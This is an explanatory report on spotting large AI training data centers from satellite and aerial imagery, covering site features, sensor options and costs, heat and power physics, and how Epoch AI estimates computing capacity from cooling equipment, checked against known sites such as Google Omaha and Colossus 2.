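# Remote Sensing Signatures of Large AI Training Data Centers

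## What a large AI data center looks like from above

An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings full of computer chips specialized for artificial intelligence and the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of the largest ones, counts buildings as one data center if they share an operator or a hardware owner and are less than about 10 km apart. Companies use AI data centers to experiment with AI models, to train them (the long computation that produces a model) and to run them for customers. In July 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, held roughly 770,000 AI chips, and its computers needed nearly a gigawatt of power, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). A gigawatt could supply around a million US homes (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025).

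Owners disclose little about many of these sites, so journalists, researchers and neighbors check on them by remote sensing, which uses images and measurements from satellites, aircraft and drones. Governments may want to do the same, since an international agreement to limit AI development would need a way to find undeclared data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying such agreements and found that six included satellite surveillance.

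### The parts of a site

The main building is the data hall, which contains rows of racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a common rack in a data center that does no AI work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* attributes most of what is unusual about the buildings to this density. From above, however, a hall looks like many very large warehouses, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white or pale to reflect sunlight. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for the AI company OpenAI, one hall covers about 45,000 square meters. All eight planned halls together take up only a tenth of the 3.5 square kilometers that Epoch AI measured for the campus.

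Much of the interesting equipment stands outside, and cooling equipment is the most conspicuous. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up their heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the hall. Sites usually get rid of this heat with air-cooled chillers or cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator: a refrigerant takes heat from the water, and fans pull outside air over the refrigerant's coils. In an image, air-cooled chillers are long boxes in neat rows with many small fans on top. The ones at Abilene have 24 fans each. A cooling tower exposes warm water to the air, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. Towers appear as rectangular blocks with a few much larger round fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, each fan is 5.5 m across. The water-cooled chillers that work with cooling towers are usually indoors. Colossus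 1, also in Memphis, has both towers and air-cooled chillers.

Cooling equipment sits outdoors because it has to release hot air or water vapor, but some designs show very little of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that the standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. It predicts that such designs will become less viable as racks get denser. ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers, also describes a shift toward warm-water systems that need no chiller. Their heat still has to leave the building, so an analyst should expect some outdoor equipment, though perhaps of an unfamiliar kind. Misidentifying equipment has already caused at least one error. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and got a power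 estimate far too large for the building.

Backup generators, most of which burn diesel, keep the computers running when the main supply fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as thin rectangles at regular spacing along the edge of the hall, without the fans that mark cooling equipment. Exhaust stacks may stick up from them. The plans for one site of Project Rainier, a group of data centers for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 generators.

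A substation converts high-voltage grid power to a lower voltage for use on the site. In the United States it is typically an open gray lot with boxy transformers, steel frames and metal conductors, and power lines often lead into it. Elsewhere the equipment may sit inside a building. Epoch AI reports that this is common in China, where viewers can still identify the substation by the cables coming out of the building. The Federation of American Scientists describes substations in the United Arab Emirates that are indoors partly because of the heat.

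Some sites also generate their own main power, usually with natural gas turbines. The turbines are bigger than the backup generators and stand in rows, each with a round exhaust stack and a square air intake. They aren't always next to the hall. Colossus 2, for example, takes its power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

The fiber-optic cables that connect a data center to the outside world leave almost no trace in images of a finished site. Vantage Data Centers brings cables onto its campuses through separate underground pathways at least 500 feet (about 150 m) apart, so that one accident can't cut them all. An executive at NTT Global Data Centers told the trade publication Fierce Network that AI customers now bring in much thicker bundles of fiber, which require more entry points and larger underground vaults. The digging might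 be visible during construction.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

All of these parts are also found at ordinary sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same air-cooled chillers as a small data center. Hospitals also have backup generators, and factories have substations. A substation beside a data hall may serve a different customer.

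Epoch AI looks for three features together: outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Each helps rule out different look-alikes. A warehouse can match a data hall in size and roof color, but it produces little heat and has loading docks and trucks along its edges where a data hall would have machinery. A factory may have a substation and cooling towers, but it has less reason to line a wall with generators able to carry a large share of its load, unless an interruption would ruin what it makes. Cryptocurrency mines seem harder to rule out because they also run chips around the clock and need large-scale grid power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 of them in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts (MW). A mine can tolerate an hour's outage, so one would expect it to have fewer generators, but this is a weak clue.

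The amount of cooling equipment relative to building size also helps identify an AI data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a 10 MW AI data center fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, about the area of a supermarket, and needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building is unusual. The cooling equipment quickly becomes less distinctive as data centers get smaller. A 1 MW data center can use an ordinary commercial air-cooled chiller, and a 100 kW one fits in a 12-meter container with the kind of packaged air conditioner that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

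The rule comes from known sites, most of them American and none deliberately concealed. The Federation of American Scientists treats patterns like these as guidelines because layouts vary between companies and countries. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a building is something else. For example, Amazon's halls lack the fans, and a site with its substation indoors has no gray lot.

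### Sensors and what they resolve

Electro-optical cameras record reflected sunlight and produce something close to an ordinary photograph. Thermal infrared sensors record the radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on their temperature. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Aircraft and drones can carry any of these sensors much closer to the ground than satellites can.

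Resolution and revisit time describe most of what a buyer gets. Resolution is the width on the ground of one pixel, and revisit time is the interval between two usable images of the same place. For the European Space Agency's (ESA) free satellites, the revisit times below come from ESA's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* and *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates*, and the radar resolution comes from eoPortal, an online directory of satellite missions. The Landsat figures come from NASA and the US Geological Survey (USGS), and the figures for Vantor's commercial fleet come from Vantor. Prices are list prices from two resellers, LandInfo (2026) for commercial satellite photographs and SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) for radar and aerial images.

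| Sensor | Resolution | Revisit time | Cost | What blocks or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free electro-optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | 5 days; 2–3 days at mid-latitudes | Free | Cloud, smoke, darkness |
| Commercial electro-optical | 30–50 cm | On order; up to 15 passes a day for Vantor's fleet | $8–25.50 per km² from archive, $16–32.50 new | Cloud, smoke, darkness |
| Thermal infrared (Landsat 8 and 9) | 100 m | 16 days each, 8 days together | Free | Cloud; coarse pixels |
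| Free SAR (Sentinel-1) | As fine as 5 m | 6 days | Free | No color or temperature; hard to interpret |
| Commercial SAR | 25 cm–1 m | On order | $675–3,250 per 5 × 5 km scene | As for free SAR |
| Aircraft and drones | 15 cm or finer | Whenever someone flies | $35–115 per km² for existing aerial images | Closed airspace, bad weather |

The revisit times overstate how often satellites that need a clear sky can get usable images. Sentinel-2's two satellites pass over every five days, but the mission's stated objective, according to eoPortal, is a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa. A third satellite is adding extra images until December 31, 2026, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*. Vantor's ten satellites can make 15 passes a day over a place that a customer has asked them to photograph, but most places on most days have no such customer.

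Free thermal images are too coarse to show equipment. One Landsat thermal pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so a whole hall at Abilene fills four or five pixels. Commercial thermal satellites record much finer detail. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m.

For most work on data centers, the practical choice is between free Sentinel-2 images and commercial ones. At Sentinel-2's 10 m per pixel, an Abilene hall covers about 450 pixels. This resolution is enough to show cleared land, new roads and a building's outline, and to tell when its roof went on. But the 5.5 m fan of a big cooling tower is smaller than one pixel, and a row of generators blurs into a strip. In a commercial image at 50 cm per pixel, the same fan is 11 pixels wide, and an analyst can pick out generators, turbines, transformers and cooling towers. The small fans on air-cooled chillers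 require finer images. A fan one meter across spans two pixels at 50 cm and three at 30 cm, so Epoch AI wants images of 30 cm or finer when it counts fans to estimate a site's power. The Federation of American Scientists considers those fans distinct only in images finer than 30 cm.

Because sharp images are expensive, analysts usually watch for changes in the free images, then buy sharp ones of the few places that merit them. New 30 cm images from Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites cost $32.50 per square kilometer, with a minimum order of 100 square kilometers, so an image of one site costs $3,250. An archive image from the same satellites costs about $560 at the minimum order. At the archive rate of $22.50 per square kilometer, covering 100,000 square kilometers once, roughly the area of South Korea, would cost $2.25 million before any discount.

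Aircraft and drones capture finer detail than satellites and can photograph a site from the side, which helps to identify the type of chiller or turbine. However, they need permission to enter a country's airspace, which satellites do not, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state is the kind of owner most likely to run a large concealed site.

### Units of power and computing

Two different power figures circulate for the same site. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone uses. Facility power adds what cooling, power conversion and lighting use. Epoch AI links them by a ratio, peak PUE (PUE stands for power usage effectiveness):

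facility power = IT power × peak PUE

It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. A site with 100 MW of IT power would then need 120 or 140 MW in total, so confusing the two figures would introduce an error of 20 or 40 MW. Cooling uses 60 to 80% of the extra power, according to a rule of thumb from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data center industry.

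Peak PUE is calculated from the most power a site can draw. The PUE that companies advertise is calculated from energy used over a period and tends to be lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

Computing capacity has its own unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. It is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, that would match the peak performance of the chips on a site. Epoch AI uses the H100's rate for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training:

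H100e = total operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100 equivalents (H100e), so a site with newer chips has more H100e than chips. Epoch AI forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, about 1.8 times the number of chips there in July.

### Finding a site, sizing it and watching it run

Remote sensing of data centers involves three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Discovery is finding a site whose location is unknown. Characterization is working out the purpose, size and status of a known site. Monitoring, in the narrow sense used here, is checking whether a finished site is running.

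Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and discovery seldom begins with an image. After the *New York Times* reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts read that some were in Madison County. They looked over images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in an Ohio business park. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The project concentrates on large sites, and many below 100 MW attract little attention, so the gap doesn't imply that anyone is hiding the rest.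 The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images suit discovery at all, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without a prior location.

Images are most useful for characterizing a known site, because the analyst can afford high-resolution pictures of it and check them against permits and company statements. Monitoring is harder because a finished site changes little in photographs, and cars in the parking lot show only that staff have come to work. Heat is a better sign that a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since their chips and cooling run continuously. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site has started up.

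The roof hides the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips but is more hopeful about rough estimates of capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite images as unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. AI racks that use ten times the power of ordinary racks should need far more cooling per square meter of hall, which gives an analyst a clue, but a hall with half its racks empty would spoil the comparison.

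No image can establish that a site is used for training, because the same hall can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and either job can keep the chips busy and the cooling fans running. The user is often unknown too, because AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon and frequently keep the arrangements secret.

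## The heat a site must reject and the power it must draw

The case for finding AI data centers from above rests on conservation of energy. Chips don't lift loads or make products that store energy, so nearly all the electricity that IT equipment uses becomes heat, according to the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE). The same is true of pumps, fans and power supplies. A site that draws 100 MW must therefore reject about 100 MW of heat, almost as fast as the power comes in. With the cooling off, 100 MW could warm all the air in a hall the size of one at Abilene by 10°C in about a minute, assuming the hall is 10 m high.

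Some proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on heat and power signatures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because their chips give off so much heat. *Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) describes power use and cooling needs as unavoidable signatures. It argues that an owner might mask one signature, but that several together make large sites detectable. Cankaya's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements.

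The site in the example below draws 100 MW. A site with 100 MW of capacity would usually release less heat, because average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

### Where 100 MW of heat can go

When heat warms air or water, the flow needed to carry it away is:

mass per second = heat per second ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For evaporation, the divisor is the energy needed to turn one kilogram of water into vapor, about 2,400 kJ.

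| Route for 100 MW | Calculation | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Air, warmed by 10 K | 100,000 kJ/s ÷ (1.0 kJ/kg·K × 10 K) | 10,000 kg, or 8,300 m³, a second |
| Evaporating water | 100,000 kJ/s ÷ 2,400 kJ/kg | 42 kg a second, or 3,600 m³ a day |
| River or sea water, warmed by 10 K | 100,000 kJ/s ÷ (4.2 kJ/kg·K × 10 K) | 2,400 kg, or 2.4 m³, a second |
| Rock, warmed by 10 K | 3.2 × 10¹² kJ a year ÷ (2,200 kJ/m³·K × 10 K) | About 140 million m³ a year |

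The fans would have to move about 8,000 cubic meters of air a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool more than three times. If the air passes through them at 8 meters a second, they need about 1,000 square meters of opening, which is why the fan arrays are conspicuous. The hot air is invisible in a photograph.

Letting the air warm by 20 K would halve the flow. Hotter coolant makes that easier and also allows the chiller-free systems that ASHRAE describes. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled racks in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. They found that dry coolers, which are radiators with fans, could provide all the cooling for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone if the water entered the racks at 49 °C. At 45 °C, the limit they cite for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the same would hold on 77% of the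 world's land.

More efficient cooling doesn't greatly reduce the heat a site must reject. Zhang and colleagues estimate that liquid cooling uses 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling, and that the best current designs could reach a PUE of 1.07. At a site with 100 MW of IT power, lowering the PUE from 1.4 to 1.07 would cut the heat from 140 MW to 107 MW, of which the computers produce 100 MW.

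Evaporative cooling needs far less equipment to remove the same heat, but it needs a water supply. The example uses 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, while the simulated sites used between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, or roughly 900 to 6,300 cubic meters a day for 100 MW of IT power. Sites in cool places use the least water because more of their heat warms the air directly. Sites in hot, dry places use the most, and chillers, where needed, add more heat. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives the example of a 150 MW data center that uses 120 million gallons a year, or about 1,300 cubic meters a day. That is a quarter of what full evaporation would take. Operators can also spray water only on warm days. Median water use fell by 70% when Zhang and colleagues raised the outdoor temperature that starts the spray from 1 °C to 20 °C.

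In cold or humid air, the vapor condenses into a white plume. Epoch AI noticed condensed vapor above cooling towers at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia in March 2026. On a warm, dry day the towers may show no plume, and the water utility's records are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite the city of The Dalles, Oregon, where Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of the city's consumption. That is about 3,700 cubic meters a day, almost exactly the amount in the example.

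A site beside a river or the sea could do without most of the fans and towers. The 1.2 GW campus under construction at Sines, Portugal, has access to a former coal plant's seawater intake basin, according to Construction Digital's *Start Campus*. ITdaily's *Sea cooling in a closed circuit* reports that the seawater warms by 10 to 15 degrees passing through the system, and that the Portuguese government allows a rise of no more than three degrees at a monitoring point in the sea. The completed system will cycle around 1,000 cubic meters a minute, according to ITPro's *Inside the Sines DC, possibly the coolest data center in the world*. That flow and the 10 to 15 degree warming imply that the water can carry away roughly 700 to 1,000 MW.

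An intake, an outfall and possibly a patch of warm water remain visible. An old power station's intake would not attract attention. The warmth of the patch depends on how much water dilutes the heat. Releasing 100 MW would warm a stream of 10 cubic meters a second by 2.4 K, but a river ten times as large by only 0.24 K. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) notes that a reactor's cooling water can melt river ice downstream, but warns that an operator can mask or disperse the heat. Satellites have followed the warm plume of a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). But a nuclear plant releases about two units of heat for every unit of electricity, so that plume carried more than 100 times the heat of the 100 MW example.

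Storing the heat underground would take a very large volume of rock. A year of heat at 100 MW would fill a cube about 520 m on a side, and the next year would need another cube. Heat spreads only several meters through rock in a year, so pipes would have to run throughout the cube. With boreholes 10 m apart, the site would need about 2,700 of them, each more than 500 m deep, and the drilling would be conspicuous. Short-term storage is more practical. A tank of 8,600 cubic meters of water, warmed by 10 K, absorbs one hour of heat. An owner who knew when a thermal satellite would pass could use such tanks to hold back heat for that hour, though the tanks would be large.

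District heating would spread the site's heat over thousands of buildings, none of them unusually warm. Demand for heat falls in summer while the chips keep running, so the site would still need enough ordinary cooling for its full load. One of the better-documented examples of heat reuse is a small one, a supercomputing center at NLR, a US national energy laboratory. According to ACEEE, it has a PUE of 1.034 and an "energy reuse effectiveness" of 0.929. The second ratio subtracts reused energy from the total before dividing by IT energy. The difference between the two ratios, 0.105, means that the center reuses only about a tenth of its heat.

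### From computing capacity to megawatts

An agreement on AI would probably limit computing capacity, but a site's heat depends on its power. The ratio of capacity to power varies with the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The table applies the ratios at Omaha and other sites to a capacity of 500,000 H100e. The Horinger figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. New Carlisle is an Indiana site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

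| Site | Capacity (H100e) | IT power | IT power for 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 220 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 400 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 430 MW |
| Google Omaha, current | 199,000 | 237 MW | 600 MW |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 630 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 1,050 MW |

With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the range for Omaha becomes about 260 to 710 MW of facility power. The site must then reject several times as much heat as the 100 MW example.

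These ratios are not independent measurements, because where Epoch AI doesn't know the chips at a site, it infers the likely type from the owner and the date, then calculates the number of chips from the IT power. An error about the chips would make the ratio wrong too. Calculating from hardware specifications gives a similar result for older chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, based on the data sheet for Nvidia's server. Multiplying by 1.14, as Epoch AI does to account for other IT equipment, gives 148 MW, or 740 MW for 500,000 chips.

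At Omaha too, a building's heat reveals little about its computing capacity. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to each of the five buildings it expects there. The first, which opened in 2024, has about 40,000 H100e. The fifth, due in 2028, would have about 400,000. An analyst who measured the heat perfectly but did not know the age of the chips could still be wrong about capacity by a factor of ten.

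### Why the signature shrinks for some sites and grows for others

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the power needed for a fixed computing capacity halves about every two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a faster rate, a 1.6-fold improvement each year, which would halve the power needed in about 18 months. If 500,000 H100e needs 600 MW today, the same capacity would need around 110 MW in five years at the slower rate.

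The largest sites have grown faster than their chips have improved. Epoch AI reports in *AI energy use* that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Over a year, power grows by a factor of 2.3 and computing by a factor of 3.3, and the ratio between them matches the 40% improvement in chips. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that efficiency also makes a given level of model ability cheaper, but that developers have spent more than the savings on larger models.

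Which trend matters for a covert site depends on its owner's goal. A developer trying to keep up with an unrestricted industry would need a site whose heat more than doubles each year. If an agreement stopped the industry from growing, a violator would only need to exceed a fixed limit, and the signature of a site at that limit would shrink as chips became more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, so the limit might also have to fall. The violator would still need efficient chips to keep its signature small. With chips like those at Horinger, it would need nearly five times the power that Google would need for the same capacity in 2028.

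### Attributing the heat

The heat must leave the site because energy is conserved, but a sensor may not record it, and an analyst may not be able to tell where it came from.

Sunlight is the largest competing source of heat. Full sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, so 100 MW equals the sunlight on a tenth of a square kilometer. At noon, the 3.5 square kilometers at Abilene receive about 3,500 MW from the sun, more than four times the power of the computers there. A data center's heat is easier to distinguish because it comes from a much smaller area and continues at night, but how well it shows up in a thermal pixel must be measured.

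Industry is the harder problem because it also runs day and night. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW, nearly as much as Abilene's computers. A chemical plant that makes 350,000 tonnes of chlorine a year, at about 2.5 megawatt-hours a tonne, draws 100 MW. A steelworks with blast furnaces gets most of its energy from coal instead. One that makes 5 million tonnes a year, at around 20 gigajoules a tonne, takes in about 3,000 MW and releases much of it as heat. US industry used an average of 120 GW of electricity in 2025, according to Ostrovsky. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's worldwide database have a combined facility power capacity of 19.6 GW.

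Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even someone with access to the utility's records can't identify a load as AI by its size, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines can also draw a steady 10 MW or more.

The way a site releases heat is more informative than the amount. Aluminum cells run at about 960 °C, and nearly half of a smelter's electricity leaves as chemical energy in the metal rather than as heat. Steelworks have furnaces, coal piles and rail yards. A data center releases all its energy as heat close to the temperature of the surrounding air, through hundreds of identical fans, and almost nothing arrives or leaves by truck. These differences rule out heavy industry fairly well, provided the data center isn't inside an industrial site, but they don't rule out a cryptocurrency mine.

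Measurements of power and heat are better for ruling out a data center than for confirming one. If an inspector can account for all the energy entering a building and it totals 2 MW, the building doesn't contain a working 100 MW data center. But an inspector observing from above may not know about every source of energy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of covert generation, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A covert plant would keep the load out of the grid's records but add to the heat at the site. A gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 150 MW of heat for every 100 MW it supplies, and a reactor gives off about 200 MW. A 100 MW data center with its own gas turbines would therefore have to reject 250 MW, including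 the heat from its computers.

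## Estimating computing capacity from cooling equipment

A data center has to remove the heat its computers produce, so the size of its cooling equipment limits how much power they can use. Epoch AI uses this limit to estimate computing capacity from the fans visible in satellite images. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains that the group first wants to know a site's power, which it can relate to both computing and cost. It concentrates on cooling because it often has little direct information about power.

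### From fans to megawatts

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because Epoch AI uses different models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space that a unit covers. To convert these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch AI gathered manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. For air-cooled chillers, the regression predicts a unit's capacity from its number of fans. Another formula leads from cooling capacity to IT power:

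IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment also removes. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling uses 60 to 80% of non-IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power uses another 40 MW, of which 8 to 16 MW goes to things other than cooling. If all of this other power becomes heat in the building, the cooling overhead is roughly 1.08 to 1.16. The examples below use 1.1.

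Multiplying IT power by peak PUE then gives facility power. Epoch AI got its default peak PUE of 1.4 by averaging the Uptime Institute's figure of 1.44, which is the average for data centers of 30 MW or more, and the 1.35 that SemiAnalysis used for a typical rented data center. Peak PUE tends to be higher for air cooling than for evaporative cooling. An error in peak PUE would distort the estimate of facility power but not of computing capacity, which depends only on IT power.

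### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides IT power by the power that each chip accounts for:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the same server as the AI chips. IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack. It calculates the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined overhead of 1.74, also based on the GB200 rack.

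H100 equivalents (H100e) are the number of chips multiplied by each chip's operations per second, divided by the H100's operations per second. The speed Nvidia normally advertises on its data sheets applies only when the chip can skip zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves that speed because, to its knowledge, most large training runs don't skip zeros.

One hall at Stargate Abilene, for example, has 103 MW of IT power, and each of its Nvidia B200 chips is rated at about 1.2 kW. With overheads, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kW, so the hall can power about 49,000 chips. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the hall's computing capacity is about 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives almost the same figures, 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e.

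A company's own chip count can be misread by a factor of two. Strictly, a GB200 is a module containing two B200 chips, and one rack holds 36 modules. But Epoch AI finds that industry sources reporting 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s rather than 100,000. It compares several sources before accepting either interpretation.

When a site's owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which chips the company owned at the time, assuming that chips go into operation one quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of the TPU v6e and TPU v7, two generations of Google's own chips. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume B200s. This reasoning could be circular because some of the ownership estimates come from studying the same data centers. For example, Epoch AI's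 figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's sites. Epoch AI therefore uses only ownership data that doesn't depend on the sites in question.

Where a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI can instead calculate IT power from them. It trusts this estimate more than one based on cooling equipment and uses it to check the cooling model.

### Google Omaha

The best-documented test of estimating cooling capacity from fans is in Omaha. In an image of one building there, Epoch AI identified seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Using its model, Epoch AI estimated the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

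A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute equals one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit gives only the water flow, and the convention for converting it to heat assumes that the tower cools the water by 10°F (5.6°C). At the same flow, a tower that cooled the water by half as much would reject half the heat. The model therefore estimated the towers' nominal size accurately from their fans, but nobody measured how much heat the towers actually reject.

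Converting cooling capacity to IT power is less reliable. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.1 gives about 190 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI currently estimates 79 MW per building, using regulatory filings and information about Google's chips as well as the cooling model. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 79 MW of IT power corresponds to 95 MW of facility power, less than half of what the towers could nominally handle.

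Several things could explain the gap. A data center has to keep running while a tower is out of service, so Google probably installed spares. Some of the towers' capacity may be for heat from the chillers' motors. Google may also have left room for denser racks, or run the towers with a smaller temperature drop than the convention assumes. The 79 MW is an estimate too and could be too low. If it is right, an analyst with only the image would overestimate the building's IT power, and therefore its computing capacity, by a factor of about 2.4.

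### Errors at known sites

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and calls its estimates for both near-perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

These figures probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new cases. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

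Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of one building at Abilene, some of them direct reports and others based on its own cooling and chip models. They gave facility power of 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. In September 2026, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW. Epoch AI notes that this is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe, the campus's developer, had reported earlier. The match supports the 147 MW figure but is weaker evidence for the cooling model, since Epoch AI had Crusoe's figure to work with.

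Colossus 2 comes closer to an independent test. In an image from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) identifies 121 air-cooled chillers that could support 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, had counted 119 chillers on August 22 and estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 chips. The owner later disclosed in a stock market filing that its first group of computers there had about 110,000 chips and used about 210 MW. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as server power alone and so puts IT power at 239 MW.

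The test wasn't blind, because an earlier version of Epoch AI's notes, which 404 Media quotes, relied partly on Elon Musk's posts about the site. The owner may also have added chillers after the image was taken and before operations began. By June 2026, Epoch AI had calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, compared with the 946 MW it derived from the filing.

Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, covered a much wider range. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they ran from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

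| Site | Estimate from cooling equipment | Comparison | Estimate ÷ comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW of cooling | 212 MW of cooling, from the permitted water flow | 0.99 |
| Colossus 1 | 200–500 MW | 300 MW, as published | 0.7–1.7 |
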